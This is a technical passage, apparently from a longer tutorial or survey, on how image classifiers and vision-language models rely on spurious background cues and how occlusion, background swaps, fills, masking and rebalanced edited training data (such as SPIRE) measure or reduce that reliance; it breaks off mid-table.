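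Covering an object can also cause false alarms. In one photograph of a garden spider, a ResNet-50 labelled the cells around the spider "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a solid shape, some of those labels changed to "garden spider", which looks like reliance on the web. He then used an image generator to remove the spider cleanly, and the model labelled the cells "spider web" again. But when he placed the same solid shape on this spider-free picture, the labels changed back to "garden spider", so they depended on the shape and not on the web alone. This is a single image, but it shows why a result from covered images needs a second check with a different kind of edit.

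### Object size and position

The results on hockey pucks and ping-pong balls suggest that classifiers rely on the background when the object is small, but small objects may also belong to unusual classes. To separate the effects of size and class, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied the size and position of the same objects. They cut out each object's bounding box, inpainted the hole, and pasted the box back at one of three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from another class. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.9% on ordinary ImageNet images.

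| Box's share of the image | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

For centred objects, changing the background lowered accuracy by 12.4 points at the largest object size and 39.5 points at the smallest. Position mattered less, since moving the object from the centre to the corner on random backgrounds lowered accuracy by four to seven points. ImageNet objects are mostly central and fill about half the picture on average, so networks trained on it get few examples of small or off-centre objects.

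Part of the loss may be due to the edit. The pasted rectangle includes a border of its old background, which blends in on the original scene but stands out on a new one. Xiao and colleagues avoided this difference by using a new background in both conditions.

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to depend less on the background, but Fatima and colleagues report an exception. Heavier data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images, raised a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. However, the drop in accuracy caused by a random background also grew, from 25.1 to 38.5 points for medium-sized objects in the corner of the image.

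Several tests flag some of the same classes, such as volleyball. It is one of the 15 classes in Hard ImageNet and among the ten highest-scoring classes for DINO and MAE in the patch-removal test. Karjauv found that, with the ball covered, a transformer still predicted volleyball in background cells in 95.9% of images. Fatima and colleagues selected it as a class with a highly spurious background because ConvNeXt often recognised it after they removed the ball. These tests use grey boxes, dropped patches, solid shapes and inpainting, so a single edit artifact is unlikely to explain all four results.

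### From a location to a named cue

None of this shows what the classifier uses in a volleyball picture. It could be the players, the net, the court, the spectators, a photographer's watermark or some combination. Someone who wants to collect better photographs, or to edit the right object out of the training set, needs to know which.

A map can narrow the search, and a person can then look at the highlighted regions, as Karjauv did. SpurLens, the system that Hosseini and colleagues built, works in the other direction and begins with names. It tests vision-language models and needs no masks:

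1. GPT-4 lists things that often appear with the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object itself and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
2. An object detector, OWLv2, looks for each proposed cue in a large set of images and gives each image a confidence score.
3. For each cue, the system takes the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
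4. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present.
5. The system reports the cue with the largest difference between the two sets.

This difference is called the recall gap when all the images contain the object and the hallucination gap when none of them do. The table shows the results on COCO, averaged over object categories.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | False alarms, cue present | False alarms, cue absent |
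|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5, released in 2026, has the smallest gaps in the table, at 10.5 points for recall and 6.5 for hallucination. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. The averages are for the strongest cues found, not typical ones.

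The system depends on the detector, which could have spurious patterns of its own. Human annotators checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 93% of them on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the detector's ranking with human labels for some cues, the gaps stayed similar.

They also combined the named cues with a removal test, dropping the patches that showed the object so that a correct model should answer "no". Qwen2-VL still reported the removed object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The overall rate is hard to interpret, because an image with missing patches is unusual input and the model also said "yes" to 5.5% of completely black images. But both sets had missing patches, so the difference suggests that the model was responding to the cue or to something that occurs with it.

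Even when a cue was known, it was hard to correct the model by instruction. When the prompt named the strongest cue, Qwen2-VL's false alarm rate with the cue present fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but its recognition rate for objects without the cue also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. The warning seems to have made the model less likely to answer "yes" in general, rather than better at recognising the object.

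### Can an attribution map reveal a cue that nobody expects?

Attribution maps are easy to read when the user already suspects a spurious feature such as a watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal reliance on such features to a user who did not know what to look for. They added chosen artifacts to training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested attribution maps, explanations that relate a prediction to human concepts, and explanations that rank the training images that influenced it.

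All three were ineffective when the artifact was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also falsely indicated reliance in models that did not use the artifact. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task.

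The objection applies directly to the Grad-CAM test in Hard ImageNet. It also applies to Salient ImageNet, where a person has to recognise from a visualisation what a unit responds to. The patch-removal index avoids part of the objection, because each influence score records a real change in the network's output and the bounding box replaces the user's judgement about which regions matter. But the index would probably miss a blurred background, because removing one blurred patch leaves all the others in place.

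Karjauv's test partly avoids the problem by covering the object and checking which predictions remain, but it can still raise a false alarm, as the garden spider example shows. SpurLens compares a model's answers on two sets of photographs, so it needs no attribution map. However, it can find only features that GPT-4 proposes and a detector can recognise, and a blur is unlikely to meet either condition.

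Background swaps and object removal are the clearest exceptions to the objection because they measure changes in accuracy, so nobody has to know the cue or see it on a map. If one class usually had blurred backgrounds, pasting its objects onto sharp backgrounds from other classes would remove the blur and lower the accuracy of a classifier that relied on it. This test could still miss a colour cast over the whole photograph, because the pasted object would keep the cast.

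## Why not simply blank out everything but the object?

With a mask of the racket, one could paint the rest of the photograph grey before classifying it. The classifier could then no longer use the player, the court or other surroundings, including cues nobody had thought of. The drop in accuracy from the original photograph to the greyed one should also show how much the classifier depends on those surroundings. Both uses assume that the grey area does not affect the prediction, but it often does.

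### Why a grey area is not neutral

An image classifier has no ordinary pixel value that means "missing". It processes grey pixels like any others, and natural photographs rarely contain large areas of perfectly uniform colour. If the classifier gives a wrong answer on a blanked-out image, the cause may be the unfamiliar blank area rather than the loss of the surroundings. Jain and colleagues discuss this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022).

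Meivar and Avidan show that an artificial fill is distinctive because its pixels are exactly constant. Even a plain studio backdrop varies slightly from pixel to pixel due to sensor noise and uneven light. They used this difference to look for cut-out objects in ILIAS, a collection for testing image search, and found the signature of a digital fill in 17.1% of its 1,232 query pictures, compared with 0.6% of its natural photographs.

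A convolutional network needs a value at every position in the image, so it has to process whatever fills the blanked-out regions. A vision transformer can drop patches instead, as Kang and colleagues did in their patch-removal test, but it must keep or drop each patch whole, even if the patch contains both object and background. If patches are greyed out rather than dropped, the transformer has to process the fill too.

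The outline of a blanked area also carries information, as the grey silhouettes in the Hard ImageNet test suggested. Blanking the background instead of the object leaves the same outline, which is legitimate evidence about the object, but networks can misread an isolated shape. In Meivar and Avidan's tests, a bench without its surroundings matched an airplane, and a frisbee matched a cake.

Training on blanked images can create a new spurious pattern. Plumb and colleagues point out that if one covers people with grey boxes only in photographs that also show a racket, every grey box in the added images appears with a racket. The classifier could then learn to detect grey boxes.

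Finally, the fill can affect the features that a network computes for the object itself. Deep networks combine information from a wide area, so if the racket is surrounded by grey, the features at its position will partly reflect the grey.

### What happens to the object's features?

Meivar and Avidan measured this effect by changing the background while always reading the features from the same place. Their test has four steps:

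1. Take an object in a COCO photograph and paint everything outside its mask grey, except for a border of a chosen width.
2. Run a trained network on the edited picture and average its features over the object's original mask. The resulting list of numbers is the object's descriptor.
3. Compare the descriptor with those of about 845,000 objects in unedited photographs. The search succeeds if the most similar object from another photograph has the same category.
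4. Divide the accuracy without any border by the accuracy on full images. The result is the share of accuracy that the network retains.

The mask in step 2 stays the same when the border changes, so any change in the descriptor must come from pixels outside the object. Meivar and Avidan ran about 3,200 searches for each network. They also replaced the search with a simple classifier trained on descriptors of full images to choose among COCO's 80 categories. The table shows its accuracy for five of the ten networks.

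| Network | Type | Full image | Object only | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | transformer | 91.7% | 60.5% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 80.0% | 49.7% | 62% |
| ViT-L | transformer | 82.1% | 47.4% | 58% |
| SigLIP2-L | transformer | 87.4% | 48.8% | 56% |
| EVA-02-MIM | transformer | 75.3% | 24.2% | 32% |

The convolutional network also lost much of its accuracy, so the effect does not require an attention mechanism. ConvNeXt-L kept slightly more of its accuracy than ViT-L, and so did the ConvNeXt in a smaller pair with matched training data and resolution. But ConvNeXt was the only convolutional design in the study, which is too little evidence to rank convolutional networks and transformers in general.

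Meivar and Avidan traced where the descriptors moved by comparing them with the average descriptors of several groups of objects. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for descriptors that point in the same direction. In searches that failed once the background was grey, the similarity of DINOv2-G's descriptors to the average for the object's own category fell from 0.65 to 0.29, while their similarity to the average for objects on plain backgrounds fell only from 0.40 to 0.31. The descriptors were then closer to the average for objects on plain backgrounds than to the average for their own category. About a third of the failed searches returned a kite, a category whose photographs have some of the plainest backgrounds in COCO.

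The loss was greatest for small objects, so blanking the background works worst for objects such as hockey pucks, for which classifiers also tend to rely on the background most.

These losses reflect more than spurious reliance. Meivar and Avidan acknowledge that the surroundings can provide useful evidence about a category, and the test also compares objects whose surroundings are blanked out with objects in unedited images. When the search was for the same individual object instead of the same category, DINOv2-G retained 98% of its accuracy, while DINO ViT-S/8, an older and smaller network, retained only 20%.

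### Does a better fill solve the problem?

A more natural fill can preserve information that the edit should remove. When Meivar and Avidan blurred the background instead of greying it, DINOv2-G and DINOv3-L retained 9 to 12 percentage points more of their accuracy. When they shuffled the background's pixels, which preserves its colours but destroys its layout, DINOv2-G's retention fell to 62.8%, from 76.2% with the blur. The network had therefore probably been using the rough layout of the blurred scene.

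They also pasted objects from INSTRE, another image-search collection, into random real scenes. Accuracy fell for all ten networks, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with a grey fill, so the unnatural look of grey cannot fully explain the drop. However, random scenes add misleading context of their own.

The ranking of the networks changed little between fills, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing networks than for measuring exactly how much one network depends on the object's surroundings.

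Smaller edits seem to cause less trouble. When Plumb and colleagues removed one kind of object at a time from COCO photographs, at least 40% of predictions changed for only 29 of the roughly 2,700 pairs they tested. Such an edit usually leaves most of the scene in place, so the result is reassuring about SPIRE's test but is little evidence about the effect of blanking the whole background.

The fill also matters less when it is only one part of a training image. Roder and Schweighofer train classifiers on birds pasted onto other backgrounds, and they must first fill the hole that each original bird leaves behind. They compared several ways to do this:

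- AOT-GAN, a network that paints plausible background, gave the best results.
- Scrambled pixels, scrambled patches and the image's average colour came close, with worst-group accuracy about two points lower.
- Random noise and a single colour for all images gave the weakest results.

A visible hole probably does little harm in this method. The background is chosen separately from the new bird, so the hole's shape is a poor clue to the label, unlike the shape of a hole left by simply removing the object from a photograph.

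### Training a network to need less context

If blanked images are a problem partly because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Meivar and Avidan tested this with an adapter, a set of extra weights that amounts to less than 0.4% of the network. They trained only the adapter, on 25,000 COCO images.

For each image, the original network processes the object with a border of its surroundings 20 to 250 pixels wide, and the network with the adapter processes the same object with a narrower border. Training pulls the adapted network's descriptor towards the original network's descriptor of the same object and away from the descriptors of other images. The area beyond the border is filled with grey, black, blur or noise, chosen at random, so that the adapter doesn't learn to handle only one fill.

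On COCO images not used in training, the share of search accuracy retained without context rose from 60.2% to 64.1% for ViT-L, from 46.0% to 50.5% for SigLIP2-L, and from 27.8% to 43.6% for EVA-02-MIM. Accuracy on full images did not fall.

The adapter also helped on INSTRE, where the task is to find the same individual object. SigLIP2-L's mean average precision on full images rose from 81.8% to 86.2%, and the loss from removing the background shrank from 7.6 points to 0.8. As a control, Meivar and Avidan trained another adapter on the same photographs with ordinary crops and colour changes. This lowered the score to 62.6%, so extra training on COCO does not explain the gain.

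A higher retained share does not prove that the descriptor contains only the object. The target descriptor comes from a picture that includes some of the object's surroundings, so the adapter may partly learn to infer the usual setting from the object. The experiments also did not test a known spurious correlation, such as the one between rackets and people.

### Separating the object inside the network

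Early masking blanks the background pixels before the network processes the image, while late masking lets the network process the full image and then discards the features outside the object. Aniraj and colleagues examined these approaches in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023).

Meivar and Avidan's results show why neither early nor late masking is a complete solution. Early masking removes the surroundings, but the fill that replaces them affects the object's features. Late masking needs no fill, but the features it keeps already contain information from the surroundings.

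They also tested a network that divides its features among "slots", each meant to represent one object. On isolated objects, it was as accurate as averaging the same features over a mask. It retained a larger share of its full-image accuracy without context (42.5% versus 33.0%) only because it was less accurate on full images.

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) trains convolutional networks to produce their own masks from image labels, without object annotations. The network computes features at several scales, from fine to coarse. At each of the coarser scales, a small additional network decides which cells of the feature grid to keep and sets the others to zero. The method then combines the remaining features, starting with the coarsest, and classifies the result. On datasets with strong spurious patterns, a penalty gradually lowers the share of cells that are kept until it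 reaches a target of 25% or 35%.

The table shows results for ConvNeXt-Tiny with and without two versions of AIM. The first number in each cell is accuracy, which for Waterbirds means worst-group accuracy. The number in brackets is the share of an attribution map that falls on the object. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, every training bird appears on its matching background. TravelingBirds tests bird species on backgrounds that no longer match those in training.

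| Dataset | Without AIM | Two scales, 25% kept | Three scales, 35% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% | 81.6% (68.3%) | 92.7% (75.0%) | 90.7% (63.0%) |
| Waterbirds, 100% | 39.6% (57.2%) | 74.0% (58.0%) | 77.1% (57.2%) |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5% (74.4%) | 77.4% (85.0%) | 71.5% (72.6%) |
| Hard ImageNet | 96.2% (36.6%) | 96.8% (40.1%) | 97.3% (33.2%) |

Both versions improved accuracy on all four tests. But the version that kept 35% of the cells did not place more of the attribution map on the object, and on three of the tests it placed less there. Better localisation therefore does not fully explain the gains in accuracy.

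Alshami and colleagues argue that the masks show what a decision is based on. The masks show which cells the classifier used, but a cell over a bird may already contain information about the water around it. The background may therefore still have influenced the decision when the mask covers only the bird.

Masking earlier in the network worked less well. When Alshami and colleagues masked the features at each stage before passing them to the next, two versions reached 72.8% and 84.0% accuracy on a bird-species dataset, compared with 88.8% and 88.7% for the corresponding versions of AIM. The early masks also tended to keep every cell, even with the penalty.

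### Keeping the background as a second opinion

Blanking the background also removes evidence that may be useful. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, therefore classify both the object and the full image, then choose between the two predictions. To isolate the object, they crop the image to the object's bounding box, which requires no grey fill but leaves some background.

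Their method, RCOR, works as follows:

1. A detector proposes boxes and gives each one a score for how likely it is to contain a complete object.
2. A classifier labels each crop and reports its confidence.
3. The method multiplies each crop's confidence by its box score and selects the crop with the highest product.
4. It multiplies the classifier's confidence on the full image by the highest box score.
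5. It uses the crop's label if the crop's product is larger, and the full image's label otherwise.

In one example, the vision-language model CLIP labelled a crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the full image "car" with 80%, and RCOR correctly chose "car". In another, CLIP labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the full image "tennis ball" with 89%, and RCOR correctly chose "apple".

The table shows results for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ObjectNet varies the background, viewpoint and rotation of everyday objects, and ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

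| Images | Full image | Centre crop | Object crop | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

The centre crop is a control because it enlarges the middle of the picture without locating the object. On ObjectNet and the animal photographs, it accounted for most of the improvement over the full image, so much of the gain there may come from making the object larger. But on ImageNet-A, finding the object made a large difference.

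The object crop did worse than the full image on Hard ImageNet, partly because the detector often failed to find the right object. Janouskova and colleagues report that accuracy improved when they gave the detector the correct class name, which would not be available in practice.

RCOR chooses between the full-image and crop predictions, which reduces the errors caused by misleading backgrounds but does not eliminate them. On Spawrious, a synthetic dataset in which dog breeds change backgrounds between training and testing, accuracy was 37.9% with full images and 94.3% with crops. RCOR reached only 83.0% because it sometimes chose a confident but wrong prediction from the full image. For fungi, which often grow in characteristic habitats, accuracy was higher with full images (47.6%) than with crops (45.0%), and RCOR reached 48.2%.

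### When is it too late to remove a cue?

If background information spreads through a network's features, changing the features at the background's own position may stop helping after some point. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, looked for this point in classifiers trained on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the scene and another object can be spurious cues to the type of car.

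They start with a photograph and a matched copy in which the cue has been removed or replaced. They run the classifier on both and save the features at every layer. At one layer, they replace the original photograph's features at the cue's position with those from the copy, then run the remaining layers. They repeat this for each layer, always starting from the unmodified features.

A score called withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect this replacement removes:

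*W*ₗ = (*z* − *z*ₗ) ÷ (*z* − *z*₀)

Here *z* is the original score for the predicted class, *z*₀ is its score on the copy without the cue, and *z*ₗ is its score after the replacement at layer *l*. Suppose the score is 8 for the original and 3 for the copy. If replacing the features at an early layer lowers the score to 4, withdrawability is (8 − 4) ÷ (8 − 3), or 0.8. If replacing them at a later layer lowers it only to 7.5, withdrawability is 0.1. Wang and Lu include only cues whose removal lowers the score by at least a set amount, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

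They call a cue locked in when withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for a set number of layers. The table shows how often this happened and at what depth. The last column compares the best replacement before lock-in with the best one after it.

| Dataset | Network | Cases with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Advantage in worst-group accuracy before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
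| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% | 7.0 points |

Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the two sets of features stayed at the cue's position. In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference spread to other positions before withdrawability collapsed. So for a while, a local replacement could still remove most of the cue's effect even though traces of the cue had appeared elsewhere.

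Some loss of withdrawability comes from the network's design. Many vision transformers base their final prediction on a separate summary token, which the replacement leaves unchanged. Once that token has collected its information, changing the image patches cannot affect the answer. Lock-in therefore means that changing the features at the cue's original position is no longer enough to remove its influence, though other changes might still do so.

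Wang and Lu use these measurements in a method called Evidence Reset. One small network chooses a layer for each image, usually one before lock-in, and another reconstructs what the features at the cue's position would have been without the cue. The original classifier stays unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the two networks.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
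| Ordinary classifier | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at the best single layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Removing the cue from the image raised accuracy on the worst group but lowered it on images where the cue matched the label. On such images in the Waterbirds dataset, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0%, compared with 97.2% under Evidence Reset. This supports the idea that changing features inside the network can do less damage than editing pixels.

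After training, Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue for every image it corrects, but not a copy of the image without the cue. Someone must therefore know which cue to remove and have a way to locate it in each new photograph.

One measure in the new preprint *Inference Dynamics* needs clarification. It divides the distance between a method's prediction and the cue-free prediction by the distance between the original prediction and the cue-free prediction. The ordinary classifier should therefore score 1, and removing the cue with the same editing procedure should score close to 0, but the reported values on Waterbirds are 0.89 and 0.36. The claim that Evidence Reset removes more of the cue's influence than image editing depends on this measure, although the accuracy results do not.

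## How can edited images stop the training data from rewarding the pattern?

A classifier learns to use people to detect rackets because this lowers its error on the training photographs. Adding enough edited copies that show rackets without people and people without rackets can remove this advantage, because the presence of a person then no longer helps to predict a racket. SPIRE adds these copies in its second stage, after the removal test has found a pattern and a user has judged it spurious.

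### The balanced distribution

The target is what Plumb and colleagues call the balanced distribution, a mix of the four splits with two properties:

- Main is as common as in the original data.
- Spurious appears in half of the images with Main and in half of the images without it.

The second property makes Main and Spurious independent. The table applies this to rackets and people, using 10,000 imaginary photographs and COCO's rounded shares.

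| Split | COCO | Balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 297 | 150 |
| Just Main | 3 | 150 |
| Just Spurious | 5,103 | 4,850 |
| Neither | 4,597 | 4,850 |

Keeping Spurious at its natural frequency could also make the objects independent, but this can drastically change the mix of images. Dining tables appear in only 10% of all images, so the ratio of forks with a table to forks without one would go from about 3:1 to 1:9. Plumb and colleagues chose a frequency of one half because it gives both kinds of image equal weight.

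SPIRE uses edited images mainly to move the training data towards this distribution, though not necessarily all the way, since too many edited images may lower accuracy on natural ones. To keep edit artifacts, such as grey boxes, from predicting Main, it also aims for half of the images with each kind of artifact to contain Main.

### A worked example with equal classes

Suppose that 100 of the 200 images in a training set contain a person and 100 contain a racket, with some images containing both. Let *p* be the share of images with a person that also contain a racket, here 0.9. The four splits then have 90 images with both, 10 with only a person, 10 with only a racket and 90 with neither.

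SPIRE fills the two small splits with edited copies from the two large ones:

- Removing the person from an image in Both adds to Just Main.
- Removing the racket from an image in Both adds to Just Spurious.
- Adding a racket to an image in Neither adds to Just Main.
- Adding a person to an image in Neither adds to Just Spurious.

SPIRE removes an object by covering its bounding box with grey, which worked about as well as inpainting. It adds an object by cutting it out of another photograph along its mask and pasting it into the same position, taking care not to cover Main.

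The number of copies follows from the sizes of the splits. Both makes up *p*/2 of the original data and Just Main makes up (1 − *p*)/2, so Just Main needs another (2*p* − 1)/2 to catch up. Two edits add to Just Main, so each must supply (2*p* − 1)/4. Each edit draws on a split of size *p*/2, which gives the probability of applying it to any one image:

(2*p* − 1)/4 ÷ *p*/2 = (2*p* − 1) ÷ 2*p*

For *p* = 0.9, this is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 0.444. Each edit therefore yields 40 copies from 90 images, and the two small splits grow from 10 to 90. The grey boxes are uninformative because 40 cover a person next to a racket and 40 cover a racket. The pasted objects are also uninformative because 40 are rackets and 40 are people.

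Shetty and colleagues had already used edited images for training, but they chose the object to remove at random. Plumb and colleagues call this method QCEC, after the paper's subtitle, and compare its effect on the splits with SPIRE's:

| Training set | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9, unedited | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| *p* = 0.9, after SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
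| *p* = 0.9, after QCEC | 90 | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| *p* = 0.1, unedited | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| *p* = 0.1, after SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| *p* = 0.1, after QCEC | 10 | 95 | 95 | 190 |

For *p* = 0.9, QCEC makes one edited copy of each image that contains either object. The 90 images in Both give 45 copies without the person and 45 without the racket, while the 20 images with only one of the objects give 20 copies with neither. The share of images with a person that also contain a racket falls from 90% to 62%, and the share of images without a person that contain a racket rises from 10% to 33%. Random removal therefore weakens the correlation considerably but does not eliminate it.

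### Negative correlations leave an artifact

When *p* = 0.1, a person is evidence that there is no racket, and the small splits are Both and Neither. SPIRE again makes 40 copies with each of four edits, which brings every split to 90 images. But it has to add an object to move an image into Both, and remove one to move an image into Neither. So all 80 images with a pasted object contain a racket, and none of the 80 images with a grey box do.

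The classifier could now label every edited image correctly from the artifact alone. QCEC has a similar problem, because only 5 of its 190 edited images contain a racket. One possible remedy is to paint grey boxes over empty background in some of the racket pictures, so that a box no longer rules out a racket.

### When the object is rare

The full balanced distribution is impractical for most objects because they appear in only a small share of images. If Spurious is rare too, putting it in half of the images without Main could require more than 100 edited images for every natural one in Just Spurious. Plumb and colleagues also want to avoid a large surplus of edited images without Main, so they still require Main and Spurious to be independent but allow the share of images with Main to change.

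For a positive correlation, SPIRE takes images from Both and adds δ copies without Spurious to Just Main and δ copies without Main to Just Spurious. It chooses δ so that Main becomes equally common with and without Spurious:

Both ÷ (Both + Just Spurious + δ) = (Just Main + δ) ÷ (Just Main + Neither + δ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Both has 90 images, Just Main 10, Just Spurious 410 and Neither 490. The equation becomes

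90 ÷ (500 + δ) = (10 + δ) ÷ (500 + δ)

so δ is 80. Just Main grows to 90 images and Just Spurious to 490. Main is then present in 90 of 580 images with Spurious and in 90 of 580 without it, or 15.5% of each. Its overall share has risen from 10% to 15.5%.

With COCO's rounded shares for rackets and people, δ would be about 252 per 10,000 photographs. Just Main would grow from 3 images to 255, so the classifier would learn about rackets without people almost entirely from edited images.

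SPIRE is designed so that half of the grey boxes appear in images with a racket. But if rackets are rare overall, an image with a grey box is still more likely than a natural image to contain a racket. In the invented example, the shares are 50% and 10%. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether one half or the natural share of Main is the better target. They chose one half because it maximises the loss of a classifier that relies on the artifact. They do not measure accuracy on edited images.

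For a negative correlation, SPIRE instead pastes Spurious into equal numbers of images from Just Main and Neither. If the splits contained 10, 90, 490 and 410 images, it would need 125 copies from each source and would have to reuse some of the 90 images in Just Main. Half of the pasted objects would appear beside Main, which avoids the artifact problem of the class-balanced case. The same method would fail in the class-balanced case, because adding equal numbers of images with and without Main can only move the share of Main towards 50%, and the share to match there is 90%.

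### When no edit can change the label

When labels describe a whole scene, SPIRE cannot move images between classes by editing an object. For example, removing an airplane from a picture of a runway does not turn the runway into a street. SPIRE instead makes one edited copy of every image, removing the Spurious object where it is present and adding it where it is absent.

A dataset might have 100 runway images, 90 with an airplane, and 100 street images, 10 with an airplane. After the edits, each class has 100 images with an airplane and 100 without, so airplanes no longer help to tell runways from streets. However, 90 of the 100 grey boxes are in runway images, so a grey box is now as good a clue as an airplane was before.

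### Random removal and feature splitting

Random object removal made classifiers somewhat more robust, even without balancing the splits. Shetty and colleagues tested two versions on COCO. One trains on each edited image with the removed object's label deleted. The other adds a penalty for the violations V-min counts, where a copy without an object scores higher for that object than a copy that still contains it.

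| Measure | Ordinary training | Random removal | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision, COCO | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Mean average precision, images with one object | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mean average precision, UnRel | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| V-min | 34% | 32% | 25% |

The penalty reduced V-min the most, partly because it trained the model on the measure itself. Random removal alone did better on UnRel, a collection of natural photographs of objects in unusual combinations, such as a dog riding a bike.

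Removing objects at random can also make a model worse. When Shetty and colleagues trained a segmentation model with random removal, its score fell from 0.377 to 0.320, because this often removed large objects such as beds and mountains, which are hard to inpaint convincingly. When they favored removing objects that the model already segmented well, and trained it not to label the filled area as the removed object, the score rose to 0.385. In natural street scenes without cars, the sidewalk score rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

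Feature splitting, which Singh and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no masks or edited images. Just before its final layer, a network describes each image by a list of features, which the method randomly divides into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the final-layer weights for the first half. The first half must therefore learn to recognise skis on their own. For all other training images, and whenever the network is in use, both halves work normally.

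The training images include 2,209 with skis and people but only 29 with skis alone. Singh and colleagues give the rare images more weight, using the square root of the ratio between the two counts, which is about 8.7 for skis. They tested the method on the 20 categories most affected by a companion object. Mean average precision rose from 24.5% to 28.8% on images without the companion and barely changed on images with it, from 66.2% to 66.0%. Multiplying the weight of the rare images by ten instead gave 30.4% without the companion but lowered the score with the companion to 60.8%.

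### The controlled benchmark

Plumb and colleagues built small training sets from COCO to compare remedies on patterns of known strength. They chose the 13 pairs of objects with at least 100 test images in every split. For each pair, they drew training sets of 2,000 images, with each object in half the images, and varied *p* from 0.025 to 0.975. They kept only the 8 pairs for which the classifier clearly relied on the pattern, because the other five left little for a remedy to correct.

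When *p* was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, SPIRE had higher balanced accuracy than QCEC, feature splitting and three methods that constrain the classifier's gradients or explanations. No method made much difference when *p* was 0.4 or 0.6, probably because the patterns were weak.

Most of the rival methods helped when *p* was 0.9 or higher, but only feature splitting helped with negative patterns, and only mildly. Tuning may partly explain this result. Plumb and colleagues chose the settings for every method on one pair, bottles and people, at *p* = 0.95, so no rival method was tuned on a negative correlation.

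SPIRE did well on negative patterns even though the artifacts from its edits predict the label perfectly there. In this experiment, at least, breaking the original correlation helped more than the artifacts hurt.

In another experiment, Plumb and colleagues gave QCEC the same grey boxes as SPIRE to separate the effect of which images are edited from how they are edited. SPIRE still had higher balanced accuracy and a smaller recall gap. QCEC reduced the hallucination gap somewhat more, but usually lowered accuracy. This supports the view that the mix of edited images matters, not just whether images are edited.

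### Retraining only the final layer

For the benchmark and the full COCO run, SPIRE retrained only the final layer of a ResNet18. The earlier layers kept the features they had learned from the biased data, so SPIRE could change how much weight the classifier gave to each feature but could not improve the features themselves. This limits what the repair can achieve if those features describe people well but isolated rackets poorly.

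In the tuning experiment, retraining all the layers did slightly worse than retraining only the final layer. With grey boxes, balanced accuracy was 69.4% for the whole network and 70.4% for the final layer. With inpainting, it was 68.2% and 70.2%. These differences are small given standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.7 points across eight trials, and they come from a single pair of objects.

### Results on all of COCO

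In the full run, SPIRE had to repair all 29 patterns it had found. For each affected object, it combined the edited images for that object's patterns and retrained only the part of the final layer that detects the object. Plumb and colleagues also scaled δ by a factor between 0.1 and 1, tuned separately for each pattern, so the final training data did not always reach full independence.

The table shows averages over eight trials. The average gaps summarise the recall and hallucination gaps over all decision thresholds. SpatialSense and UnRel both contain unusual arrangements of objects, and the classifiers were not trained on either.

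| Measure | Ordinary classifier | SPIRE | Feature splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
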